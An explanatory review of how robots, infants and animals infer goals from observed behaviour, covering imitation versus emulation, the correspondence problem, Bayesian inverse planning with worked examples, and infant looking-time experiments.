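# Learning what to imitate: how robots, infants and other animals infer goals from observed behaviour

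## The problem of what to copy

Social learning means acquiring a skill or knowledge from another individual, often just by watching. Psychologists study it in children, and biologists study it in apes, monkeys, dogs and birds. Since the 1990s, engineers have also tried to build it into robots, so that a person could teach a robot a task by performing it. A demonstration includes many details that aren't part of the lesson, so all these learners have to pick out the parts worth copying.

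Suppose a demonstrator moves a cup to one side of a table, wipes the table with a cloth, scratches an ear and puts the cup back. An observer who then takes a turn could copy the path of the demonstrator's arm, or repeat the steps in order, including the ear scratch. The observer could also use any method that leaves the table in the same state, or adopt the demonstrator's goal of having a clean table.

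With the same table, cup and cloth, these candidates lead to much the same behaviour, except for the ear, and a bystander could hardly tell which one the observer had copied. They lead to different behaviour when the scene changes.

| What has changed | Copying the arm's path | Copying the order of steps | Copying the table's final state | Taking over the wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no cup | The hand closes on air, then wipes | The observer is stuck at the first step | The observer wipes at once | The observer wipes at once |
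| The cloth is half the size | Strips of table stay dirty | The wiping takes longer, then comes the ear | The observer wipes until the surface matches | The observer wipes until the surface is clean |
| The demonstrator's cloth was greasy and left a smear | The arm repeats its sweep, whatever comes of it | The steps follow in order, whatever comes of them | The observer leaves a smear too | The observer leaves no smear |

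The smear matters because the final state differs from what the demonstrator wanted only when the demonstrator fails or causes something by accident. The cup is also harder to interpret than it looks. Moving it aside helped the wiping only because it was in the way. Putting it back may be part of what the demonstrator wanted, a clean table with everything else as it was, or it may be habit, and an observer can't tell which from one viewing.

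### Movement, result, goal and intention

A movement is what the demonstrator's body does. A result is any change in the world that an action produces, whether intended or not, and the means to a result are the particular movements that bring it about. A goal is the state that the demonstrator acts to bring about. An intention is the plan that the demonstrator chose for reaching the goal, including the reason for choosing those means.

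The difference between a goal and an intention is the easiest of these to miss. Carpenter and Call (2007), in *The question of 'what to imitate'*, illustrate it with an actor who pushes a lever with his foot and a robot that is told to imitate him. The robot might well use its foot, if it has one. If the actor's arms are broken, the movement and result are the same, and presumably the goal is too, but it may now be more appropriate for the robot to use its hands, because the actor's reason for using a foot does not apply to it. Copying unusual means only when the demonstrator was free to use easier ones is called rational imitation.

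Imitation means copying the demonstrator's means as well as the result. Emulation means reproducing the result by one's own means, as when the observer wipes the table left-handed with a paper towel. Both terms name combinations, and Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, argue that researchers should look at the components first. They compare the usual vocabulary to a chemistry that has molecules but no atoms. The components they propose are actions (the movements), results and goals. Mimicry is copying the action alone, emulation the result alone, and "goal emulation" the goal alone, as when the observer wipes away a smear that the demonstrator left behind. Their "imitative learning" combines all three, which makes it stricter than imitation as defined above, because the observer must also share the goal.

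The scheme is useful in practice because an observer can attend to the result on one trial and the movement on the next, which makes a label such as "imitator" or "emulator" too blunt for a whole species. Carpenter and Call also allow for finer levels within each element. An action includes its general shape and style and, at a finer level, the choice of hand and the position of the fingers. An instruction to copy the movement must therefore also specify how detailed the copy has to be.

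They later added context as a fourth element, because the surroundings affect the other three. An observer with a stiffer stick than the demonstrator's must move it differently. If a box's lid has stuck, an observer may copy every movement exactly and still fail to open it. If the food at the end of a rake is rotten, an observer may conclude that the person pulling the rake wants something else.

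Breazeal and Scassellati (2002), reviewing robots that imitate people, found little consensus on operational definitions. In their own glossary, goal emulation means producing the same end product as the demonstrator by a different form of behaviour, which Carpenter and Call simply call emulation. A claim that an animal or machine "imitates" is therefore of little use unless we know which of the elements it copied.

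### Why the question went to robot builders

Engineers have long been able to build machines that copy movement and nothing else. Breazeal and Scassellati point to the animatronic figures in amusement parks, which replay recorded postures very accurately but cannot respond to changes around them. Such a figure could keep making a wiping motion above a table without ever lowering its hand to reach the surface.

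Robots that learned from watching people did better than this, but often because their designers had decided in advance what the robot should copy. Breazeal and Scassellati, in *Challenges in Building Robots That Imitate People*, list the simplifications these designers made. One group used white objects on a black background with nothing else in view. Others assumed a single demonstrator who was always visible and always performing the task the robot was meant to learn. Most systems had one fixed criterion of success, which limited them to a strictly specified task. These simplifications were reasonable, since perception was hard enough by itself.

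Roboticists were already working on how to turn a demonstration into the robot's own movements, but Carpenter and Call thought the most interesting problem was which aspects of a demonstration the robot should copy at all. They suggested that it is often more useful for the robot to infer the demonstrator's goal and adopt it, and to copy actions and results only where the demonstrator intended them and the task needs them. This advice built on experiments with children, who face the same ambiguities a household robot would.

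Breazeal and Scassellati describe a person who sets a glass jar near a robot, rubs his hands together and starts to unscrew the lid. Partway through, he stops to wipe his brow, glances at the robot to check on it, and goes back to the lid. On film, these are all movements of the same body within a few seconds of each other, but they have different roles. Unscrewing the lid is part of the task, while wiping his brow is part of neither the task nor the teaching. The glance is part of the teaching, so the robot should use it without copying it.

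If a robot learning to open a jar also copies the demonstrator wiping their brow, it has made an obvious mistake. Children often copy steps that visibly do nothing towards the result, a habit called overimitation, but this may not be a mistake, because they may have social reasons for it. So copying only what the task needs is a sensible rule for a robot that opens jars, but it probably doesn't accurately describe what human learners do.

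### Five questions about imitation

In *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn list what to imitate as one of five questions for research on imitation, along with whom to imitate, when, how, and how to evaluate the attempt. They complain that most robotics research had addressed only "how", for one robot and one task at a time, with methods that did not carry over to other robots.

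Children are selective about whom they copy. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* (Hodges, 2014) reviews experiments on trust which show that children favour informants who have been right before. But if the more reliable informant was badly placed to see the relevant facts, children tend to believe a less reliable one who had a better view. They also prefer to learn what a new toy can do from other children, and what a new object is called from adults.

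A robot also has to decide when to imitate. If its battery is low, for example, it may have to choose between watching a lesson and recharging. Breazeal and Scassellati propose that it weigh the quality of the teaching and the chance of seeing the lesson again against its need for power.

The question of the table and the jar is *what* to copy, which is separate from *how* to copy it. *Effective Robot Task Learning by Focusing on Task-relevant Objects*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, distinguishes the two as most roboticists would. A robot working on "how" tries to reproduce the trajectory of an action, while a robot working on "what" tries to deduce what the demonstrator meant to do.

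*How to judge success* depends on what the robot was supposed to copy. Breazeal and Scassellati ask whether a robot has succeeded if it rotates the lid but leaves it on the jar, pulls the lid off without twisting, or smashes the jar. The first robot did well if it was supposed to copy the movement, and the third did well if the only goal was to open the jar. Almost everyone would reject the smashed jar, because people assume the demonstrator had the unstated goal of opening the jar without breaking it.

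### The correspondence problem

Even if the observer decides to copy the movement, it still has to work out what would count as the same movement. This is far from obvious when the observer has a different body, and Nehaniv and Dautenhahn show in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* that it is not obvious even between two people. If a demonstrator facing you raises her left arm, you can raise your own left arm or mirror her by raising your right. If she picks up a brush, you can take that brush from her or find another of the same type.

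The choices multiply when the two bodies are less similar. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe Louis Herman's studies of dolphins that imitated people. A person's waving forearms corresponded to the dolphin's pectoral fins, and a person's legs to its tail. No anatomical rule matches legs to a tail, but the dolphins behaved as if they had found that match, or at least the experimenters recognised it in their behaviour.

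A demonstrator passes from a starting state through a series of subgoals. Informally, the correspondence problem is for the observer to find actions that its own body can perform and that lead from a corresponding starting state through corresponding subgoals. What counts as a solution depends on the meaning of "corresponding", which Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define mathematically.

Let X be the set of states that the observer and its surroundings can be in, and Y the same for the demonstrator. A correspondence has two parts. The first, Φ, is a list of pairs (x, y) of states that count as matching. The second, Ψ, is a list of pairs (s, t) of action sequences that count as matching, where s is something the observer can do and t something the demonstrator can do. Write xs for the state that the observer reaches by carrying out s from state x, and yt likewise for the demonstrator. The two lists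 must then satisfy one condition:

if (x, y) is in Φ and (s, t) is in Ψ, then (xs, yt) is in Φ.

In words: from matching states, matching actions lead to matching states.

The definition pairs sequences of actions because the observer may need several actions to match one of the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator lifts the cup with one hand while wiping the table with the other, and the observer is a one-armed robot. The robot has to move the cup, let go, pick up the cloth and wipe. These four actions correspond to the demonstrator's one combined action, provided "cup out of the way, table clean" counts as the same state for both.

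Sometimes an imitator cannot exactly match what it observes. Alissandrakis and colleagues studied this problem with simulated chess pieces, each of which tried to follow another piece's path using only its own legal moves. A bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, so if a queen moves one square sideways from white to black, the bishop can only finish on a nearby square.

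In the formal version of the problem, the observer divides the demonstration into k pieces, and a function d measures how far the observer's state and action are from the demonstrator's in each piece. The best copy has the smallest total distance. Roboticists can choose among several such measures, and their choice determines what kind of copying results. The observer mimics if d compares only movements and emulates if d compares only states. When k = 1, only the final state matters.

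An observer that has solved the correspondence problem still does not know what to copy. Many correspondences exist between any two bodies, and Nehaniv and Dautenhahn state that whether one of them is good depends on the evaluator's viewpoint. Choosing what to copy therefore means choosing d, and a robot's designer usually makes that choice.

They also use "goal" more loosely than Carpenter and Call, who mean a result that somebody wishes to bring about. In the looser sense, a bacterium that follows a chemical gradient towards food has a goal, with no mental state behind it. A robot can therefore match every subgoal of this kind in a demonstration without attributing a wish to anyone.

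### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Nobody can see an inference take place. Researchers have to work from what observers do, from machines that they build, or from mathematics.

Researchers measure looking time in infants who are too young to copy an action such as wiping a table. An experimenter repeatedly shows the infant a hand reaching for an object until the infant's attention drops, then changes either the hand's path or the object, and times how long the infant looks. Longer looking when the object changes than when the path changes suggests that the infant had been following the goal and expected it to stay the same. It does not show that the infant would use this expectation to decide what to copy.

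Copying gives more direct evidence of that decision, but only if the demonstration distinguishes between the candidates, as the table with the missing cup does. When movement and result change together, an observer could copy faithfully by attending to either. Failure to copy is also ambiguous, because an observer may understand a goal but not want to achieve it, or lack the skill to do so.

Helping removes one of these doubts. Mimicry cannot explain why somebody hands the wiper a fresh cloth, because the wiper never made that movement, but familiarity with how wiping usually goes still might explain it. Roboticists also care about helping for its own sake. *Learning From and About Others* gives the example of a robot assistant for astronauts, which must understand its human partner's goal as well as the visible action to give the right help at the right time.

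Robots provide a different kind of evidence, because their builders know exactly how they work. Breazeal and Scassellati contrast researchers who study animals, who start from a behaviour and ask what abilities it requires, with roboticists, who start from a few abilities and try to construct the behaviour. A robot that wipes the right table shows that its mechanism is enough for the task, but not that a child uses the same one, since many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

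A proof can show, as no experiment can, that some question about a demonstrator's goal cannot be answered from behaviour, however long the observer watches. A person who wipes a spotless table every evening may want it clean, or may just like wiping. If both goals predict the same movements in every scene the observer will ever see, watching for more evenings will not help. Such a result holds only under its assumptions, and experiments are needed to test whether real people and real observers meet them.

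## Working back from an action to its goal

A single action fits many goals. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, the developmental psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007) give the example of a friend in the kitchen who pours water from a bottle into a cup. She might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup down or measure the water, and an observer can't tell which from the pouring alone. Predicting an action from a goal is no easier. Someone who knows that the friend wants coffee still can't deduce her next move, because there are countless ways to get coffee, including one that starts with planting a coffee bush in the garden.

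Both are inverse problems: the evidence alone doesn't determine the answer, so the observer has to add an assumption. In vision, for example, infinitely many arrangements of objects would cast the same flat image on the retina, and the visual system narrows them down partly by assuming that light comes from above. That assumption works outdoors but can fail under artificial light. For actions, Csibra and Gergely propose that the most useful assumption is that the action is efficient.

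### The teleological stance

A teleological explanation accounts for something by the purpose it serves. Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, describes a "teleological stance" with three elements: the action, the goal, and the situational constraints, meaning the physical facts that limit what the agent can do. The principle of rational action connects these elements by stating that agents reach their goals by the most efficient action available in their situation.

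An observer can use this principle as a test, accepting "she did this to get that" only if the action was an efficient way of getting it. The observer can also use it to infer any one of the elements from the other two. Suppose a woman's hand travels in a high arc over a tall jug and comes down on a cloth. Someone who sees the jug and the cloth can predict the arc before the hand moves. Someone who sees the arc and the jug, but not where the hand lands, can guess that she is reaching for something behind the jug. If a screen hides the jug, someone who sees the arc and the cloth can guess that something tall is behind the screen.

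If the observer can see the whole table and only the cloth is on it, the explanation fails the test. Either the cloth wasn't the goal, or it was only part of it, or the observer has missed something. The most efficient path isn't always the shortest, since a longer one may take less effort, and infants seem to allow for this.

All three elements are facts about the world, present or future. The observer doesn't have to consider whether the woman wants the cloth or has noticed the jug, or anything else about her mind. Gergely can therefore credit one-year-olds with the teleological stance while doubting that they can attribute beliefs and desires to anyone. He acknowledges that other psychologists, including Michael Tomasello and Deborah Kelemen, think infants of that age have some grasp of mental states.

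On the mentalistic view, an observer explains the arc by the woman's desire for the cloth and her belief about what is on the table. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. It usually yields the same predictions as the teleological stance, because people's beliefs about the table in front of them are usually true. The predictions differ when the woman is mistaken. Suppose someone quietly removes the jug, and she reaches for the cloth without looking. Her hand still makes the arc, although this is now an inefficient way to get the cloth. An observer who considers only the real table cannot explain the arc, but one who keeps track of beliefs can explain it by her belief that the jug is still there.

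*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) treats the first view as a limiting case of the second. If the agent can see everything that matters, its beliefs match its surroundings, and the observer can ignore those beliefs.

Some theorists favour a simulation account, in which observers need no principle of efficiency because they can run their own planning in reverse and ask what desire would make them do the same thing. Csibra and Gergely think simulation works well for predicting people who resemble the observer, but helps little when the actor isn't human or the action is new to the observer. Observers might also just remember what the same action led to last time. Such associations are fast, but they can't pick the goal out of several familiar effects. For example, running reliably makes people sweat, but someone running towards a bus stop is presumably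 trying to catch a bus.

Csibra and Gergely think the mechanisms can complement each other. Teleological reasoning is slow and depends on what the observer knows about the agent's body and surroundings. A quick association can supply a first guess, which the observer can then check by teleological reasoning.

### The Bayesian version

As a strict test, efficiency gives a yes or a no. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, argue that this can't be how people do it, since too many goals would pass and real agents sometimes act in unexpected ways. Observers need degrees of confidence that can rise as they see more. The proposal is inverse planning, which means inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed action a sensible plan. It rests on Bayes' rule:

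P(goal | action, situation) ∝ P(action | goal, situation) × P(goal)

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given". The left-hand side, the posterior, is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the action and the situation. P(action | goal, situation) is the likelihood, which is how probable the action would be if the agent had that goal. P(goal) is the prior, the goal's probability before the agent did anything. Strictly, the prior also depends on the situation, because it should exclude goals that are impossible there. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

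Planning enters through the likelihood:

P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost is the total distance or effort, for example, that it would take the agent to reach the goal if it started with this action. The function exp is the exponential, so each extra unit of cost divides an action's probability by the same factor. This time the probabilities have to add up to 1 across all the actions the agent could take.

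The rationality parameter, β (beta), represents how reliably the observer assumes the agent will choose its better options. At β = 0, the agent picks at random regardless of cost. As β grows, the agent becomes almost certain to choose the lowest-cost action, and the formula approaches the strict principle of rational action. At values in between, the agent usually does the sensible thing. A value of β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the costs, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β.

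### A woman lights a lamp with her head

Suppose a woman switches on a lamp by pressing it with her head. An observer considers two possible goals. Either the woman just wants light, or she wants to light the lamp *with her head*, so that the means are part of the goal. The second goal is odd, so it gets a prior of 0.1 and the first gets 0.9. Using a hand takes 1 unit of effort, using the head takes 3, and β is 1. A person with the second goal always uses her head. These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data.

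If her hands are free, a person who only wants light will use her head with probability

exp(−3) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)) = 0.050 / (0.368 + 0.050) ≈ 0.12.

The product for "just light" is 0.9 × 0.12 ≈ 0.107, and for the odd goal, "light with the head", it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The posterior for the odd goal is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.107), or about 0.48, up from a prior of 0.1 after a single observation.

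Now suppose that her hands are occupied, so she can only turn on the light with her head. She will then use her head with probability 1, whichever of the two goals she has. The products are 0.9 and 0.1, and the posterior stays at 0.10. The observer has learned nothing about her goal, because her occupied hands are enough to explain why she used her head.

| What the observer sees and assumes | Probability of this if she only wants light | Posterior that the head is part of the goal |
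|---|---|---|
| Hands occupied, β = 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Hands free, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Hands free, β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Hands free, β = 2 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Hands free, β = 1, she does it twice | 0.01 | 0.89 |

When β is 0, the observer learns very little from a strange choice, because people who choose at random often make strange choices. The more rational the observer takes the demonstrator to be, the more strongly her use of her head suggests that she had a reason for it. Seeing her repeat the action also strengthens this inference, provided her goal stays the same.

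The observer can also use the posterior to predict whether she will use her head the next time her hands are free, by averaging the probability that she would do so under each goal, weighted by that goal's posterior. At β = 1, after one demonstration with free hands, the probability that she uses her head again is 0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 0.12, or about 0.54. After a demonstration with occupied hands it is only about 0.21, even though she made the same movement. Infants' copying shows a similar contrast, although psychologists dispute the reason.

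### Tests on adults

Looking times from infants are too coarse to check a formula like this one, so Baker and colleagues turned to adults, who can give ratings. In their first experiment, they showed sixteen people animations of a mouse running through a box to a piece of cheese. In one condition the mouse always took a fairly direct route, which happened to cross an unmarked point. In the other it went out of its way to cross that point. After the first run, which was identical in both conditions, everyone leaned towards predicting a direct route on future runs. With each further detour, people grew more confident that the mouse would pass through the point again, even from a new starting place. The model reproduced this gradual shift once the researchers had fitted a curve to convert its probabilities into ratings.

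The 2009 paper is a much harder test because it compares several models. Baker and colleagues told sixteen people that they would watch intelligent aliens, which appeared as dots moving on a grid of 17 by 9 squares. A, B and C marked the possible goals, and a wall stood in the way, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap. Participants watched 99 animations, each of which paused partway so that they could rate how likely each goal was. The models gave the alien a penalty of 1 for a straight step, √2 for a diagonal step and 1 for standing still, until it reached its goal.

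Three of the models used inverse planning and differed in the goals they allowed. In the fixed-goal model, the alien has one destination, and any detour counts as noise. The changing-goal model adds a small probability, after each step, that the alien switches to another goal. In the subgoal model, the alien may visit another place before its final destination. The fourth model was a rule of thumb that the goal is whatever the alien has just moved towards.

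A second group of 16 people saw longer paths and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people saw up to four routes to a single goal and then predicted the alien's route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Judging the goal partway | Judging it afterwards | Predicting a new route |
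|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The correlation of 0.97 is only slightly higher than the 0.96 achieved by a rule that involves no planning. The two are close because on most paths the alien was heading straight for something, so any reasonable method would find the goal. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes mainly from a small number of trials.

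Those trials are the best evidence in the paper. The alien walked around a wall, even though a gap in the wall would have taken it straight to B. It then crossed squares that were equally on the way to A and B. By then, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The last-move rule gave the two about equal probability because it leaves out the earlier detour. In some trials the alien then turned towards B. People switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability because of all the earlier steps. The changing-goal model matched people's ratings in both cases.

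No single model fitted people's ratings best in every experiment. Changing goals fitted best in the first two and subgoals in the third, which is a concern because a researcher who can pick a new model for each experiment can fit many different results. Baker and colleagues address this by calculating how probable each model made the aliens' paths, without using the participants' ratings. In every experiment, the model that best explained the paths also best matched the ratings, so an ideal observer choosing between the models would have made the same choice. This makes the pattern reasonable, but it doesn't show that the participants actually chose between models.

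In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model did best with β at 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β at 2, even though the participants and the aliens were the same. A model with too few kinds of goal must treat purposeful movement as noise, so a low β may reflect the observer's limited list of goals more than the agent's carelessness.

The exact value of β did not matter much. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier version of the work, tried values from 0.25 to 4. In the first experiment, the correlation stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 for the fixed-goal model and between 0.91 and 0.98 for the changing-goal model across this range.

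The participants were small groups from one university's pool of volunteers, and people are good at finding their way through mazes. The instructions also told participants that the aliens were intelligent, so the experiments did not test how people recognise an agent. The results do not show whether observers apply a theory of rational action or simulate the alien with their own planning, and Baker and colleagues accept that their models fit either account.

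### Where the candidate goals come from

In the maze task, the researchers gave the models the list of goals, the penalty for each step and the effect of each move. The comparison with participants was fair because they could see the letters too, but someone watching a friend in a kitchen has no list of what the friend might want.

The list of possible goals can be too long, because a goal with enough subgoals, such as visiting every square the agent crossed, can explain any path perfectly. The prior reduces this risk by giving elaborate goals a low starting probability, so that an observer infers them only from strong evidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone walking home from work. One small detour could be chance, but if the person goes a few blocks out of the way at the same spot every day, they are probably stopping for groceries.

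Someone still has to choose the prior, and that choice affects the inference. In the lamp example with free hands and β at 1, reducing the prior for the odd goal from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers its posterior from 0.48 to 0.08.

Leaving out a candidate explanation can do as much damage. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe treat using the head when the hands are free as a sign that using the head is part of the goal. Gergely suggests that infants may instead infer that the head has some advantage over the hand that they hadn't noticed. Suppose we add this explanation to the lamp example with a prior of 0.1, leaving 0.8 for "just light", and assume that a person who knows of the advantage always uses her head. The two unusual explanations now have posterior probabilities of about 0.34 each, and "just light" has 0.32. More demonstrations with free hands would rule out "just light" but could never distinguish the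 other two, because the person would use her head every time under both.

### The cost of planning for someone else

To calculate a likelihood, the observer has to know what a sensible plan for each candidate goal would look like. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, object that this means solving all of those planning problems in advance, which is infeasible outside the simplest settings. In the maze, three goals with one possible subgoal anywhere on the grid make roughly 450 combinations, and a second subgoal raises that to about 70,000. Planning is harder still when the agent can't see everything. Baker and colleagues note that optimal planning is then intractable, which is one reason they left beliefs out of their models.

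Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to how β represents mistakes. It describes an agent who works out the costs correctly but sometimes slips when acting. People often do the opposite, correctly carrying out a plan that is bad because they didn't look far enough ahead. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key to get closer, not realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can then never reach the gem. Some methods of recognising plans assume that the agent can always reach its goal, so they can't identify the gem as the goal here.

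They address both problems by assuming that the agent's planning ability is limited too. Each time the agent plans, it has a search budget, a maximum number of future states to examine, which varies at random. It looks first at the states that seem to lie on the shortest routes to the goal, judging by the length of the path so far plus a rough estimate of the distance left, though this order is also partly random. When the budget runs out, the agent sets off towards a promising state it has found. It plans again only when it reaches the end of this partial plan or something unexpected happens.

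This saves the observer work as well. The algorithm keeps a limited set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. Whenever the agent moves, hypotheses that predicted the move gain weight and the others lose it. The algorithm extends a plan only when the agent has moved past the end of it, so it never has to plan all the way to every goal. It drops weak hypotheses, but it can bring a goal back if the agent comes close to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the algorithm was more accurate than a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning (estimating a numerical measure of what an agent wants from its behaviour), often with orders of magnitude less computation. The observer still needs a set of possible goals to start from.

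*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds two more kinds of error to the limited planner. The agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, or carry out an action it never planned. The hypothesis is that this model will fit people's judgements about agents that make mistakes better than earlier models do. In the experiments, participants see mistakes in goals, plans and actions.

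Modelling agents more realistically makes their goals harder to infer, because each kind of error the model allows is another possible explanation for the same behaviour. The woman at the lamp may have wanted to use her head, failed to think of her hands, or bumped into the switch by accident. A machine that assumes the wrong kind of mistake can draw the wrong conclusion about what she wanted.

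## Looking-time experiments with infants

Infants of three or six months can copy very little of what they see, so psychologists use their looking times to study goal attribution. Goal attribution means treating another's action as directed at a goal and using that goal to predict what the other will do.

### What the method measures

Infants look less and less at an event they see repeatedly, a decline psychologists call habituation. In a typical experiment, each trial lasts until the infant has looked away for two seconds in a row. When the infant's looking time over three successive trials has fallen to half that of the first three, the experimenter switches to the test events. In the more careful studies, the person timing the looks doesn't know which event is on the screen.

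Experimenters usually show infants a pair of test events and compare how long they look at each. This method relies on violation of expectation, the idea that infants look longer at something they didn't expect. Novelty also attracts infants, so in good designs the event meant to surprise them resembles the habituation event more closely than the other test event does. If infants still look longer at the event meant to surprise them, the novelty of the movement can't be the reason.

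A difference in looking time shows that infants can tell two events apart, but not why they look longer at one of them. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, describe a continuing debate over whether longer looking reflects a violated expectation or a perceptual preference, such as a liking for faster movement. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, add that when an infant looks for 8 seconds after one event has ended and for 10 seconds after another, it can be unclear whether she had predicted the outcome or is only making sense of it afterwards. Equal looking times are also ambiguous, because the infant may have had no expectation or may have been tired.

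Researchers have used versions of the looking-time method to test apes and dogs and to compare infants with neural networks. Its main uses in studying goals come from two experiments in the 1990s.

### A jump with nothing to jump over

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested whether infants could predict a new action from a goal. Twelve-month-olds watched an animated shape jump over an obstacle to reach its goal. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two test events. In one, the shape made the same jump, and in the other it moved straight to the goal, which the infants had never seen it do. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump. Another group had first watched the same jumps with the obstacle beyond the goal, where it blocked nothing. When the obstacle was removed, these infants did not look longer at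 the jump.

The teleological stance predicts this result, since jumping over nothing is an inefficient way to reach a goal. In 1995 the researchers wrote that infants could take the intentional stance. Their *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) extends the evidence to 9-month-olds but instead describes the infant's explanation as purely teleological, with no mental states in it. Looking times can't distinguish between the two descriptions here, because the shape never holds a false belief about the obstacle.

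*Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) sets out simpler explanations that don't require infants to compare costs. Infants may have a rule that agents move in straight lines when nothing is in the way. They may have learned during habituation that this particular shape is efficient. Or they may have noticed that it jumps just high enough to clear the barrier, and so expect no jump when there is no barrier.

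Liu and Spelke showed twenty 6-month-olds a red ball with eyes and a smile. The ball moved towards a blue cone until a barrier dropped in front of it, then backed up and jumped over the barrier. During habituation the barriers were 3, 5 or 6 units high. At test the barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball either made a low jump that the infants had never seen or repeated its highest jump from habituation. Both paths were curved, so expecting the ball to move in a straight line would not favour either one. Infants looked for an average of 16.2 seconds at the high jump and 11.4 seconds at the low one.

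Every jump took 0.9 seconds, so the high jump was also faster, and infants might just like speed. A second experiment repeated the movements but placed all the barriers beyond the cone, so none of the jumps was necessary. If infants only liked high, fast jumps, they should have responded as they did in the first experiment.

The first experiment has a further problem because the ball always rose exactly 3.5 units above the barrier, except in the high test jump. Infants could have learned that margin without thinking about effort. The third experiment made the margin harder to learn by showing infants a ball whose earlier jumps had all been pointless, because the barriers were beyond the cone. Infants expected an efficient jump from this ball too. Liu and Spelke conclude from the three experiments, with 60 infants in all, that infants expect agents to minimise the effort of their actions,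 whether or not the agent has been efficient before.

An observer who considers effort can also work out how much somebody wants something. A person who will climb a high wall for one toy, but only a low wall for another, presumably values the first toy more. In 2017 Shari Liu, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Elizabeth Spelke tested this inference with 10-month-olds. The infants watched an animated agent that was willing to make a greater effort to reach one target than the other. When the agent could later reach either target without any obstacle, infants looked longer if it chose the one it had worked less hard for. The result held whether the agent had to jump barriers, climb ramps or cross gaps, which makes it less likely that infants had only linked one target with a particular-looking movement. In terms of inverse planning, they used the effort of an action to estimate the reward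 of reaching the target.

### A hand and two toys

In her 1998 experiments, Amanda Woodward tested what infants take to be the goal of a reach. Each infant watched an actor reach for and grasp one of two toys side by side on a stage, such as a bear and a ball, until the infant habituated. The experimenter then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event, the hand followed the same path as before and grasped the other toy. In the second, it took a new path to the original toy.

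Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the new toy, even though it moved along the familiar path. Six-month-olds did the same, and 5-month-olds showed a weaker pattern. When a rod about the size of the arm touched the toy instead, 9-month-olds did not show the pattern. Woodward interpreted the results to mean that infants treat the toy as the goal of a human reach and the path as a detail.

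In a later review, Woodward argues that simpler factors, such as repeated contact between hand and toy, don't readily explain the effect. The rod makes contact too. If an actor reaches for one object without having seen that another is present, 6-month-olds don't expect her to keep choosing it once she can see both. This also counts against a simpler explanation, because they should have expected it if they had only learned to associate her hand with that object. The finding also suggests that infants take some account of what the actor can see, which the strictest version of the teleological stance leaves out.

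Infants also responded differently when a person touched a toy with the back of her hand. According to Király and colleagues (2003), Woodward took this as a sign that infants at first attribute goals only to highly familiar actions such as grasping. This familiarity could come from watching other people grasp, from learning to grasp themselves, or from both.

### Does an infant have to reach first?

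Three-month-olds usually can't pick up objects by themselves, and in Woodward's test they look equally long at the two events. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave 3-month-olds mittens covered in Velcro, so that a toy stuck to the mitten when an infant swiped at it. After a short session with the "sticky mittens", infants looked longer when an actor reached for the new toy. The researchers concluded that acting on objects had helped the infants see other people's reaches as directed at objects.

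Similar links appear with more complicated actions. Young infants often fail to pull a blanket to reach a toy lying on it, even when they are physically able to. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, describes a similar change with age in how infants understand other people's actions. When somebody opens a box with a toy inside, toddlers and older infants take the toy to be the goal, but younger infants do not. In another version, 12-month-olds as a group understood that a person pulled a cloth to get the toy. At 10 months, infants who were better at pulling cloths themselves were more likely to understand this.

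That correlation could reflect general maturity, so training studies are more informative. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, taught eighty 9-month-olds to pull in a toy with a cane. Half had the lesson before a test of goal understanding and half after it. In the test, the experimenter hooked a cane around one of two toys without moving the toy, then let the infant choose one. The researchers counted a choice of the same toy as evidence that the infant had understood the goal.

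Training improved performance, particularly among infants whose parents had reported weaker skills at this kind of problem-solving. Infants who took the test before training drew on the skills they already had. An infant may choose a toy because the cane has drawn attention to it, and infants who have just played with a cane may find the cane more interesting. The study therefore supports a role for experience but does not directly measure expectation.

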